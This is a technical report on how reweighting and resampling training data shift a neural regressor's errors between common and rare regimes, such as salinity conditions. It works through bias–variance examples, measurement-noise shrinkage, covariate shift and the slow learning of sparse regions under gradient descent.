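# How rebalancing a neural regressor's training data moves its errors between regions, and why rare conditions stay poorly fitted

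## Regressors, input regimes and the ways to rebalance training data

A neural regressor is a neural network that predicts one or more continuous numbers from inputs. Oceanographers use such networks to estimate sea surface salinity from satellite readings, and climate modellers use them to replace slow calculations, such as the drag that small atmospheric waves exert on the wind. The network is a formula with many adjustable parameters. Each training example pairs inputs with a true value, and training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the predictions are from the true values. The usual loss in regression is the squared difference between prediction and true value, averaged over all the examples.

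*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) calls this average the empirical error. The expected error is the same average taken over the whole distribution the examples came from. For a fixed model and independent examples, the empirical error is an unbiased estimate of the expected error, but neither average shows how the error divides between common and rare conditions.

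A regime is a set of conditions that an analyst groups together by place, physical state or some other variable. A rare regime supplies few of the training examples.

### The loss as a sum over regimes

If the regimes do not overlap and together cover all the data, the average loss splits exactly:

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_K L_K

Here p_k is the share of the data that falls in regime k, and L_k is the mean loss within that regime. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of dataset composition on this identity. For a continuous target, the sum becomes an integral and the density of each target value replaces the share.

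Suppose a rare regime holds 5 percent of the data and has a mean loss of 1.0, while the common regime has a mean loss of 0.10. Halving the rare loss reduces the total loss by 0.025, but so does a much smaller improvement in the common loss, from 0.10 to about 0.074. A sufficiently flexible network might still bring every L_k to its minimum at once. The regimes' shares of the data matter when the regimes compete for the same parameters, or when training stops before the rare regime has caught up.

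Kowatsch, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalance in Regression Datasets*, deliberately created such a competition. They generated data whose true values clustered around 0 and around 1, and kept the number of examples near 1 fixed while adding more near 0, so the rare cluster lost no information. They trained a small network on these data, using absolute rather than squared error as the loss. As the ratio of common to rare examples rose from 1 to 20, the overall mean absolute error fell from 0.10 to 0.05, while the error in the rare cluster rose from 0.09 to 0.90. A model that always predicted 0 would have had an error of about 1.0 there. At a ratio of 20, the rare cluster makes up one twenty-first of the data, so an error of 0.90 there adds only about 0.04 to the overall average.

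The average error can be just as misleading on measured data. Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, trained networks on nine tasks that infer a physical quantity from sensor readings. For PM10, a measure of airborne particles, the mean absolute error was 54.7. It rose to 242.1 when they divided the range of true values into equal-width bins and weighted each bin equally. For battery charge, where the true values are spread far more evenly, the same change raised the error by only 6 percent.

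### Bias and spread

Within one regime the errors have a mean and a scatter around that mean. The mean of prediction minus truth is the regional bias, and the scatter is the random spread. With squared error the two add up neatly, in an identity that *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) derives for prediction errors:

mean squared error = (mean error)² + variance of the error

A regime with a bias of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has the same mean squared error, 0.25, as a regime with no bias and a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging a hundred predictions with independent errors shrinks the standard deviations tenfold, to 0.04 and 0.05, but the first regime keeps its bias of 0.3. That bias would also remain in a monthly regional mean, or in a climate simulation that adds up a small force at every time step.

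The bias over the whole dataset is again a sum weighted by shares, but its positive and negative terms can cancel. The invented figures below, for a salinity regressor, show how large this cancellation can be.

| Regime | Share of data | Bias (g/kg) | Share × bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | 0.80 | −0.015 | −0.012 |
| Very salty seas | 0.15 | −0.120 | −0.018 |
| Fresh river plumes | 0.05 | +0.600 | +0.030 |
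| All data | 1.00 | | 0.000 |

The model is biased in every regime, although its errors average to zero overall. Its predictions are shrunk toward the mean, so they vary less than the true values, and the model overestimates the salinity of fresh water and underestimates that of salty water.

A global bias of zero is also easy to achieve. The last layer of a regressor normally adds an adjustable constant to its output. If the mean error over the training set were not zero, shifting that constant would lower the squared error, so the mean error must be zero at the minimum, whatever the regional biases are.

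### Three things to balance by

Rebalancing means changing how much each regime counts in training, and an analyst must first decide which variable defines "too common" and "too rare".

One option is to rebalance on the observed inputs. *Sampling To Improve Predictions For Underrepresented Observations In Imbalanced Data* (2021) proposes thinning out the crowded parts of the input space in factory records, which cluster tightly because operators hold the process within a specified range. Stocksieker, Pommeret and Charpentier (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Imbalanced Regression*, redraw examples so that the inputs follow a chosen distribution. Each redrawn example keeps its own true value, so the distribution of true values at any given input doesn't change.

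Most research on imbalanced regression balances by the target value instead. *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2021) aims for good performance across the entire range of target values, and tests on data spread evenly over that range. Balancing by target can give two examples with the same inputs different weights because their outcomes differed. If heavy rain followed a given set of readings one time in ten, and heavy rain gets extra weight, it will follow those readings more than one time in ten in the reweighted data.

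The third option is a regime label that is not among the model's inputs, such as the river basin a sample came from. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten test datasets, attaches such a label to every example, such as a hospital, region or camera. The label is available in training, but in some of the applications the finished model receives only the ordinary inputs. Identical inputs may then come from regimes with different weights, and the model cannot tell which regime an input came from. The same quantity, such as latitude, can be an observed input in one regressor and a hidden label in another that uses only the satellite signal.

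### Weights, copies, omissions and new data

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight. In importance weighting, the weight is the ratio of the desired distribution to the actual one. If a regime has 5 percent of the examples but should carry half the total weight, each of its examples gets a weight of 10 and every other example gets about 0.53. Developers of AI weather models commonly weight each squared error by the area of its grid cell, as Masi and Balestriero (2025) explain in *SAFE*, because points on a grid with equal steps of latitude and longitude are closer together near the poles. Without these weights, the polar regions would count for more than their share of the Earth's area.

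Resampling changes how often an example appears. Repeating every rare example ten times gives it the same total influence as a weight of 10, and dropping common examples at random has, on average, the effect of a smaller weight. Analysts use both to build an equalised training set, with about the same number of examples in every bin of the chosen variables. In practice, the methods have somewhat different drawbacks. Dropping examples discards information about common conditions. Repeating rare examples adds no new information, and Stocksieker and colleagues warn that a model may overfit the few observations that are repeated. Large weights cause a related problem. Rolf and colleagues point out that the weighted loss remains an unbiased estimate of the loss of interest but becomes very noisy when a group is badly underrepresented.

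Collecting new data is a different kind of step. Rolf and colleagues model the expected loss in group g as

σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

where n_g counts the examples from that group, n counts all examples, and δ_g is a floor that more data cannot lower. The remaining symbols are constants that they fit to experiments. Copies and weights leave the number of distinct examples in the group exactly where it was. In their experiments raising the weight of small groups could help, but the composition of the dataset mattered more consistently. *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* (2026) keeps the two steps apart for similar reasons: its conclusions concern where to spend new simulation runs, and it leaves the reweighting of existing runs as a separate, cheaper comparison. Between the two lie methods that manufacture artificial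 rare examples, for instance by interpolating between real ones.

### Measuring imbalance in a continuous quantity

When a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, an analyst can tell which class is rare by counting the examples of each. Counting doesn't work for a continuous quantity such as salinity, because nearly every value occurs only once when it is recorded to enough decimal places. The analyst has to group values into bins or estimate a smooth density, and which values count as rare then depends on the bin width or the degree of smoothing.

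Yang and colleagues sorted one age-estimation dataset into one-year bins, which held between 1 and 7,149 photographs each. Weighting photographs in inverse proportion to these counts would give the single photograph in the emptiest bin as much total weight as the 7,149 in the fullest. Such weights grow without limit as the estimated density approaches zero, and Wibbeke, Rohjans and Rauh (2025) note in *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* that practitioners have had to cap them separately for each dataset. Some methods avoid such weights by classing every value beyond a threshold as "rare", but their results depend heavily on the threshold, according to *DADIR* (2026).

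How well a network fits a rare value also depends on the data nearby. Two ages may each have three photographs, but if one of them lies between well-filled ages, the network can learn from the photographs on both sides. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving an age dataset and a 100-class image dataset the same uneven counts. The correlation between test error and count was −0.76 across the classes but only −0.47 across ages. After they smoothed the age counts so that nearby ages contributed to one another, it strengthened to −0.83. Inputs add the problem of dimension, because ten bins for each of five variables make 100,000 cells, most of which will be empty in a dataset of ordinary size.

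No binning settles what the balanced distribution ought to be. Kowatsch and colleagues make that choice explicit with a relevance measure μ, which assigns each set of target values a non-negative importance. If P(S) is the probability that a true value falls in the set S, the data are μ-balanced when, for any two sets S and S′,

μ(S) ≤ μ(S′) implies P(S) ≤ P(S′)

Two equally relevant sets must then be equally probable. If a set's relevance is the number of classes it contains, this is the usual rule that all classes should be the same size. If an interval's relevance is its length, data over a bounded range are balanced when they are uniformly distributed. No dataset can be balanced in this sense over an unbounded range, because infinitely many intervals of length one cannot all have the same positive probability. If relevance is how often conditions occur in the world (the natural distribution),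 data that follow that distribution are balanced. Whether a dataset is imbalanced therefore depends partly on what someone wants to use it for.

Kowatsch and colleagues recommend measuring imbalance with the Wasserstein distance, which for a single variable is the area between two cumulative distribution curves, one for relevance and one for the data. On three real datasets, this distance had a correlation of 0.89 with a relevance-weighted prediction error, partly because the error's weights come from the same two distributions. For inputs, Stocksieker and colleagues define imbalance with two thresholds. A sample is (α, β)-imbalanced if, in some region that should hold at least a share β of the cases, the observed share differs from the proper share by more than a fraction α.

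### Distribution shift and the two open questions

A model is often used on data that differs from its training set, which is called distribution shift. Koh and colleagues describe the data as a mixture of regimes and distinguish two ways the mixture can change. In subpopulation shift, the regimes stay the same but their proportions change, as when a salinity model trained mostly on the open ocean is used along coasts. In domain generalization, the model meets regimes that were absent from training. Weighting the training examples can in principle correct for changed proportions, but it can't help with an absent regime, which has no examples to weight. Most of the practical difficulty comes from regimes that are present in the training data but have very few examples.

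Reweighting raises two questions, the first of which is where the errors go. If the three regimes in the salinity table get equal total weight and only the constant in the last layer can change, training brings the weighted mean error to zero by lowering every prediction by 0.155. The bias in river plumes falls from +0.600 to +0.445, but it grows from −0.120 to −0.275 in the salty seas and from −0.015 to −0.170 in the open ocean. The model as a whole, previously unbiased, is now 0.155 too low when the regimes occur at their natural frequencies. A real network can adjust far more than one constant, so it may avoid some or all of this added bias. Theory and experiment are needed to determine how much.

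The number of training examples does not fully explain why rare regimes stay biased, sometimes even after rebalancing. In *Quantification of Data Imbalance*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and Rauh (2025) found only a moderate correlation between a sample's rarity and the size of its error, for both neural networks and tree-based models. Some rare conditions are fitted reasonably well and others are not.

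## Theory of the ideal fit: when weights change what a regressor learns

A regressor can be biased in rare regimes even with unlimited data and training that reaches the exact minimum of the loss. Under these conditions, weights can move the bias from one regime to another, depending on the form of the model and the information in its inputs. Having too few examples or stopping training too soon can also cause a poor fit in rare regimes, which the report covers later.

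### The best prediction under squared error

A regressor with no inputs must predict a single number for every case. Of the two parts of its mean squared error, squared bias and variance, only the bias depends on that number, so the best choice is the mean of the true values. Shalizi (2024), in *Regression*, a textbook chapter, extends the argument to a regressor f with inputs X. Write Y for the true value and E for the average over the whole distribution:

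E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(μ(X) − f(X))²], where μ(x) = E[Y | X = x]

The function μ is the conditional mean, the average true value among all cases that share the same inputs. The first term measures how much the true values vary among cases with identical inputs, and no prediction can reduce it. The second term is zero when the regressor outputs μ(x) everywhere. Shalizi points out that this holds even if the inputs do not cause the target. For example, it holds when an input is a satellite reading that depends on the salinity being estimated.

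A regressor that outputs the conditional mean has zero bias in every regime defined by its inputs, however rare. For example, if water temperature is an input, its errors in water below 10 °C average to zero. This may not hold for regimes that depend on something else, such as a hidden label or the true value itself.

### Weights that depend only on the inputs

Now multiply each example's loss by a positive weight w(x) that depends only on the observed inputs. The expected loss becomes

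E[w(X) Var(Y | X)] + E[w(X) (μ(X) − f(X))²]

Setting f = μ still makes the second term zero, so the best prediction is the same for all such weights. For example, if a reading occurs equally often with true values of 9 and 11, giving that reading a weight of 10 counts both values ten times, and their average is still 10.

A slightly more general formula covers weights of any kind. If each example carries a weight W, the best prediction at inputs x is

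f(x) = E[W Y | X = x] / E[W | X = x]

When all cases with inputs x have the same weight, W cancels. When their weights differ, the prediction moves toward the outcomes with more weight. In the earlier example, where heavy rain follows one time in ten, giving every heavy-rain case a weight of 9 would raise the predicted chance from 10 to 50 percent.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied how to weight training data when the distribution of the inputs changes between training and use, but the distribution of outcomes at any given input stays the same. This change is called covariate shift. The analysis covers parametric models, which have a fixed formula and a fixed number of adjustable parameters. As the dataset grows, equal weights are optimal if some setting of the parameters reproduces the truth (the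 model is well specified), and importance weighting by the inputs is optimal if no setting does (the model is misspecified). For datasets of moderate size, the best weights lie between these two.

The first result holds because the true parameters have the lowest expected loss at every input, and therefore the lowest average loss over any distribution of inputs, as Tian (2024) shows in the course slides *Lecture 3*. The loss there is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model assigned a low probability to the observed outcome. With squared error, the model need not describe the whole distribution of outcomes. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) counts a regression model as correctly specified whenever it includes the conditional mean.

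*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems where the model is well-specified, the ordinary unweighted fit reaches the best error rate any algorithm can guarantee and needs less data than the weighted fit. It also proves that the weighted fit is optimal in the worst case under certain kinds of misspecification.

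### A model that is too simple

Suppose 90 percent of the data sit at x = 1, where the true value is 1, and 10 percent sit at x = 2, where it is 4. The model is y = bx, a straight line through the origin, and no such line passes through both points. Setting the derivative of the weighted squared error to zero gives

b = Σ w x y / Σ w x²

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which match the points' shares of the data, b = (0.9 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.4) = 1.31. The line is 0.31 too high at the common point and 1.38 too low at the rare one. Equal weights give b = 1.8, and the line is then 0.8 too high at the common point and 0.4 too low at the rare one.

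| Weights (common / rare) | b | Error, common | Error, rare | Mean squared error, 90/10 mix | Mean squared error, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 1.31 | +0.31 | −1.38 | 0.28 | 1.01 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 1.57 | +0.57 | −0.86 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.80 | +0.80 | −0.40 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Increasing b within this range lowers the error at the rare point and raises it at the common one. The top row has the lowest error if the model will be used on the 90/10 mix, and the bottom row if it will be used on equal numbers of common and rare points. This follows from Shimodaira's result for misspecified models. The middle row is a compromise of the kind Kimura and Hino describe, which raises the importance weights to a power between 0 and 1 (here one half) to make the fit more stable.

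Adding a squared term gives the model y = bx + cx², which passes through both points when b = 0 and c = 1. Any positive weights then produce this same curve, with zero error.

According to *The Truth about Linear Regression*, a chapter of Shalizi's textbook, the best coefficients in a linear regression depend on the distribution of the inputs unless the true relationship is linear. In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) define a fitted quantity as well specified if it stays the same whatever the distribution of the inputs. An analyst can test this by refitting the model several times, each time giving the most weight to a different part of one input's range, and checking whether the coefficient changes.

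Buja and colleagues ran the test on counts of homeless people in census tracts of Los Angeles. The coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative when the weights favoured tracts with few such residents and positive when they favoured tracts with many. Ordinary regression gives a single coefficient for both kinds of tract. In their experience, nearly all models are misspecified to some degree, so they find it more useful to ask where a model is wrong than whether it is. The same test would work on a neural regressor by tracking the prediction at a fixed input instead of a coefficient, although the prediction will always move somewhat when the training set is finite.

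A penalty on large parameters can make weights matter even when the model has the right form. Such penalties are common in machine learning because they limit overfitting. If the truth is y = βx and training minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty of ωb², the best slope is

b = β E[x²] / (E[x²] + ω)

With ω = 0.25 and E[x²] = 1, the fitted slope is 80 percent of the true slope. If extra weight on extreme inputs raises E[x²] to 4, the fitted slope rises to 94 percent of the true slope.

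The effect of the weights depends on whether the model can represent the conditional mean, as a large neural network may be able to. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied this for kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very rich families of curves and serves as a theoretical stand-in for very wide networks. They proved that the fit approaches the best available approximation to the conditional mean, where the weights determine what "best" means. All weights therefore lead to the same answer if the family contains the conditional mean, but otherwise the wrong weights leave an error that no amount of data removes.

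Flexible models can be misspecified too, for example when the family contains only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. Gogolashvili and colleagues argue that extra capacity brings a model closer to the well-specified case, which would explain why large models often seem robust to covariate shift. If so, a rare regime where the true function changes abruptly could still force a trade-off on a model that is flexible enough everywhere else. Their proofs concern kernel methods, so this is plausible but not proven for trained networks.

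### A regime that the inputs do not reveal

Extra capacity does nothing when the inputs fail to separate two regimes. Suppose that one set of inputs occurs in both. The true value averages 10 in the common regime, which supplies 90 percent of these cases, and 14 in the rare regime, which supplies the rest. The conditional mean is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 14 = 10.4

This prediction is 0.4 too high in the common regime and 3.6 too low in the rare one. If the analyst gives the regimes equal total weight, the best prediction becomes 12, which is 2 too high in the common regime and 2 too low in the rare one. Ignoring the scatter within each regime, the mean squared error on the natural distribution rises from 1.44 to 4.

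The two biases always differ by 4, because the regressor outputs one number for two regimes whose means differ by 4. Changing the weights moves that number between 10 and 14. The same effect occurs when a regression omits a relevant variable. *The Truth About Linear Regression* (2013), an earlier lecture with almost the same title as Shalizi's chapter, lists this among the reasons that regression coefficients change, because the coefficients depend on the distribution of unobserved variables as well as observed ones.

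An input that identifies the regime removes both errors, since the regressor can then output 10 in one regime and 14 in the other. An imperfect clue helps much less. Suppose a new input indicates the correct regime 90 percent of the time, whichever regime the case belongs to. The common regime has nine times as many cases, so half of the cases marked "rare" are actually common. The best prediction is therefore 12 for cases marked "rare" and 10.05 for cases marked "common". The bias in the rare regime shrinks only from −3.6 to −2.2.

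Equal weights have a stronger effect once this clue is available. The best predictions become 13.6 and 10.4, and the bias is −0.72 in the rare regime and +0.72 in the common one. The gap between the biases is now 1.44 instead of 4, partly because of the information in the clue and partly because the weighted fit no longer discounts it. The weights still increase the bias in the common regime, which was only +0.24 without them.

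### Noisy inputs

Measurement noise hides information in a more gradual way. Let s be the true value that the regressor must predict, measured from its mean, and let the only input be x = s + n, where n is random noise with mean zero, independent of s. Write σ_s and σ_n for the standard deviations of signal and noise. A linear regressor predicts λx, and its error is

λ(s + n) − s = −(1 − λ)s + λn

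The mean squared error is therefore

(1 − λ)² σ_s² + λ² σ_n²

The first term comes from shrinking the signal and the second from letting noise through. A slope of λ = 1 removes the first term but admits all the noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

λ = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_n²)

The shrinkage factor λ is the signal variance divided by the sum of the signal and noise variances. When the signal and noise are both Gaussian, λx is the conditional mean, so no network can improve on it. For other distributions, λx is the best straight-line fit.

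With a signal standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, λ = 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. A case whose true value lies 3 units below the mean gives a reading of −3 on average, so the regressor predicts −2.4 on average, an overestimate of 0.60.

Yet the same regressor is unbiased at every reading. Among all cases with a reading of −3, the true values average −2.4, which is what the regressor predicts. Most of these cases are less extreme than their reading, because moderate values are so common that the reading is more likely to come from a moderate value with unlucky noise than from a truly extreme one. The bias appears only when analysts group cases by true value, as they usually do to define a regime such as "very fresh water" or "extreme wind".

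*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) derives the same factor for astronomical measurements. It shows that neither more examples nor more accurate true values reduce the bias, because the factor depends only on the spread of the signal and the noise in the inputs. The follow-up, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025), tests whether neural networks behave differently. Ting drew 1,000 training inputs evenly between −5 and 5, set the true value to twice the input, added noise to the inputs and trained a network with more than 4,000 parameters. The slope of predicted against true values was about 0.9 when the signal's standard deviation was three times that of the noise, 0.5 when the two were equal, and 0.1 when the ratio was 0.3. A plain linear regression followed the same curve. Changing the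 strength of a penalty on the network's parameters made no difference.

Ting concludes that the shrinkage has nothing to do with a shortage of extreme examples, since it persists in evenly spread data. His formula supports only the narrower claim that evenly spread data do not eliminate the shrinkage. The shrinkage still depends on σ_s, the spread of the true values in the training set, which an analyst can change. Partly for this reason, Ammar, Labroue and colleagues (2016), in *Building a Learning Database for the Neural Network Retrieval*, equalised their training set for satellite salinity estimates.

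Suppose the analyst reweights the examples by true value so that the standard deviation of s in training doubles from 1 to 2, while the noise stays at 0.5. The factor rises to 4 / 4.25 = 0.94.

| | Training spread 1 | Training spread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage factor λ | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Bias at a true value of −3 | +0.60 | +0.18 |
| Random spread at a fixed true value | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Bias at a reading of −3, natural distribution | 0 | −0.42 |
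| Mean squared error, natural distribution | 0.200 | 0.225 |

Weights can do this because they depend on the true value, which varies among cases with the same reading. In Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1, a true value of −2 is about 12 times as common as one of −3. With a standard deviation of 2, −2 is only 1.9 times as common, so a reading of −3 becomes much better evidence of a true value near −3. Weights based on the noisy reading would leave the conditional mean unchanged, because all cases with the same reading would get the same weight.

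Rebalancing reduces error in the extremes but increases it near the mean. At a true value of −3, the mean squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.25. Within about 1.3 standard deviations of the mean, it rises because the extra random spread outweighs the reduction in bias. In a Gaussian population, roughly four out of five cases lie in that central range.

Equalising makes the training distribution flat instead of Gaussian, which changes where the remaining bias sits. If the true values are spread evenly over a range much wider than the noise, a reading near the middle is as likely to be too high as too low, and the best fit barely shrinks it. At the ends, there are no training examples further out, so every plausible alternative lies further in. For a case at the very end of the range, the average prediction is too far in by about 0.9 noise standard deviations, or 0.45 units in this example.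 The ends usually hold the rarest conditions in the natural data, so equalising can remove most of the shrinkage and still leave a bias in the cases it was meant to help.

### Choosing weights for a place of use

If p is the training distribution and q the distribution where the model will work, then weighting the training loss by q/p gives the expected loss under q, because p cancels:

∫ (q/p) × loss × p = ∫ loss × q

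The formula gives the ideal weights only after someone has chosen q, and the ratio must be for whatever changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes. Kimura and Hino contrast this with target shift, in which the distribution of true values changes but each true value still produces the same distribution of inputs. An example of target shift is an instrument with fixed noise that moves from the open ocean to a coast where salinity varies more. For a hidden regime, the regime's share of the cases changes.

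In the example with means of 10 and 14, the best prediction is 10 + 4r, where r is the rare regime's share. A regressor trained for a share of 10 percent predicts 10.4, which is 1.6 too low on average in a place where the share is 50 percent. A regressor that weights the two regimes equally predicts 12, which is 1.6 too high on average where the share is 10 percent. No single set of weights suits both places. Even with the right weights for a share of 50 percent, the prediction has a mean squared error of 4.

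Lowering that floor takes better inputs. Averaging four readings of the same signal with independent noise cuts the noise standard deviation in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.25. The shrinkage factor rises to 0.94, the same value the analyst reached by doubling the spread of the training data. But the random spread at a fixed true value falls to 0.24 instead of growing to 0.47, and the mean squared error on the natural distribution drops from 0.20 to 0.06.

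Real inputs rarely all carry the same signal. In simulated spectra of stars, with iron content as the target and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, Ting found a slope of 0.63 using the 10 most informative wavelengths and 0.85 using the best 100. At a ratio of 100, the best 100 wavelengths gave a slope of 0.998 when all the stars had the same temperature. The slope fell to 0.81 when temperature varied by up to 2,000 kelvin either way, because the wavelengths no longer carried the same signal.

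When better measurements are unavailable but the size of the noise is known, the fitting method can account for the noise. Ting's follow-up paper introduces LatentNN, which estimates the true input of every training example together with the network's parameters. One term keeps each estimated input close to the noisy reading, and another keeps the network's output for that input close to the recorded true value. The correction works best when the noise is less than about half the spread of the signal. It counters the shrinkage without changing the mix of training examples, but it cannot recover information about an individual case that was lost to noise. In the one-reading example above, a regressor with no shrinkage would have zero bias at every true value and a random spread of 0.50. Its mean squared error on the natural distribution would be 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the shrunken fit.

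## Theory of training: slow learning in sparse regions, and weights that fade

The results so far describe the best fit a model could reach with unlimited data. Real training moves toward that fit in small steps, often stops before reaching it, and uses a finite number of examples. Any of these can leave predictions biased in a rare regime, even if the network is flexible enough and its inputs identify the regime perfectly.

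### Why a rare regime falls behind

Gradient descent, the basic training method, takes each small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Each regime influences that direction in proportion to its share of the data and its remaining error, so a rare regime has little influence at first.

Suppose two regimes hold 90 and 10 percent of the data and depend on separate parameters, so that fitting one doesn't affect the other. Both start with the same error. In suitable units of time, the fraction of the error that remains in a regime with share p is

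e = exp(−p t)

At t = 5.1, the common regime has 1 percent of its error left, while the rare one still has about 60 percent. If the analyst gives the regimes equal total weight, p becomes 0.5 for both, and each has about 8 percent left at t = 5.1.

| Training time | Weights | Error left, common | Error left, rare | Mean squared error, 90/10 mix (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | natural | 17% | 82% | 0.092 |
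| 2 | equal | 37% | 37% | 0.135 |
| 5.1 | natural | 1% | 60% | 0.036 |
| 5.1 | equal | 8% | 8% | 0.006 |

Equal weights at first give a higher overall error than natural weights, because they slow learning in the regime with most of the data. By t = 5.1 their overall error is lower, because nearly all the error that remains under natural weights is in the rare regime. The rare regime's error also falls to 1 percent under natural weights, but only at t = 46. In this example, the weights move error from one regime to the other only temporarily.

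Regimes in a real network share parameters, so a step that corrects a common case also changes the predictions for rare ones. This helps when the regimes follow similar rules, as neighbouring ages did in the photographs that Yang and colleagues studied, but it can also do harm. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) tracked neural classifiers over successive epochs (passes through the training data). The loss on the minority class mostly rose in the early epochs, and the share of minority training examples classified correctly fell to zero before it recovered.

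### Sparse regions and fine detail

The neural tangent kernel describes this sharing mathematically. It is a function K(x, x′) that measures how far the prediction at x moves when training corrects the prediction at x′. In a very wide network each parameter hardly changes during training, so the kernel stays almost the same from start to finish. The error e(x) then follows a fairly simple equation:

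de(x)/dt = − ∫ K(x, x′) e(x′) p(x′) dx′

Here p is the density of the training inputs. Dense regions contribute more to the integral, so they determine most of what the network learns early in training.

Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, used this equation to work out how long a network takes to learn a wave of frequency k. Their formula for the training time at a point x is

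time ∝ k^d / p(x)

where d is the number of coordinates of the input, 2 for points on a circle and 3 for points on a sphere. They proved a version for the circle, in which the number of steps is at most of order k² divided by the lowest density, apart from logarithmic factors. For higher dimensions the formula is a conjecture that their experiments support.

Basri and colleagues divided a circle into three regions with data densities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and the network's learning speeds were in the ratio 1 : 1.96 : 3.89. The match was looser on a sphere, where the network learned the denser half 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast when it had two, three and four times the density of the other half. They attributed the shortfall to the sensitivity of these experiments to sampling.

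On the circle, a pattern twice as fine, in a region with a tenth of the data density, takes forty times as long to learn. Both effects would slow the learning of rare conditions that also contain sharp changes, such as the edge of a river plume.

Basri and colleagues trained a network on the sum of a slow wave and a fast ripple, with many training points in one half of the input range and few in the other. The network needed 40 epochs to fit the slow wave well in the sparse half, and by then it had also fitted most of the ripple in the dense half. If the ripple were measurement noise, no single stopping time would suit both halves, because stopping early enough to avoid fitting the noise in the dense half would leave the slow wave poorly fitted in the sparse half.

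Weighting the examples can even out learning speeds between dense and sparse regions. In *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022) weighted each example by roughly one over the local density, so that the loss approximates an average over the whole input space. Grid-cell area weights in weather models serve the same purpose. Yu and colleagues proved that, with their weights, the learning speed depends on the pattern's frequency, as it does for evenly spread data, apart from an error that shrinks as the training points fill the space.

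In their experiment, a two-layer network learned a sum of nine sine waves from 1,140 unevenly spaced points on a circle. With the weights, the network learned low frequencies before high ones, and the number of training steps needed grew with the square of the frequency. The theory does not guarantee that order without the weights, and in the experiment the order was less clear without them. The error that remains in their theory limits what weighting can do in practice, because a few heavily weighted points cannot represent a pattern that varies between those points.

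### Catching up in trained networks

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, studied the delay for a broad class of losses without assuming a very wide network. They proved that when the minority contributes little to the loss, every minimum of the full loss lies close to a minimum of the majority's loss alone. Training can therefore get close to a solution that ignores the minority, then take a long time to reach the nearby minimum of the full loss because the gradients there are tiny.

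They measured that last stretch with an image classifier whose minority group made up about 3 percent of the data. They started from a minimum of the loss on the majority alone, then trained on all the data until the network reached the nearby minimum of the full loss. This took 469 epochs on average, although the parameters changed by only about 0.6 percent.

In another experiment, Bachoc and colleagues cut one of ten image classes from 5,000 pictures to 50. The networks took 145 to 450 percent more epochs to reach 90 percent training accuracy on that class than to reach 90 percent overall. The delay was longest for the smallest network and shortest for the largest. They therefore recommend larger networks and longer training, but warn that large networks can also pick up spurious correlations.

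Part of the delay arises because plain gradient descent takes smaller steps when the gradient is smaller. In the two-regime example, sign descent would remove the delay completely, because it moves every parameter at the same speed regardless of its gradient's size. Newton's method would also remove it, because it divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss. Both are proportional to the regime's share, so the share cancels.

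*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) analysed these methods in the harder case where the groups share parameters. It derived bounds on how long training stays in an initial stage that favours the majority. As the minority shrinks, the bounds grow more slowly for sign descent and Newton's method than for gradient descent, and tests on linear regression agreed closely with the theory. Sign descent is a simplified version of Adam, a widely used family of optimisers. AdamW, a member of that family, learned minority data better than plain gradient descent in classification and language modelling. But Bachoc and colleagues' preliminary runs with AdamW still showed a similar relative delay, so changing the optimiser probably reduces the problem without removing it.

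### When the weights stop mattering

Weights that only change the speed of learning have no effect on a network that trains for long enough. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows this with exact formulas for a small model, which ends at the same fit with or without weights. The model fits class labels using squared error, and every training example has its own adjustable features. If each majority class has R times as many examples as each minority class, the model learns to tell the majority classes apart about √R times sooner than the minority classes. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make it learn both distinctions at the same time.

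They saw the same early pattern in a small network trained on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Without weighting, the network could separate the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare digits only at step 183. With weighting, it was improving evenly on all four by step 70.

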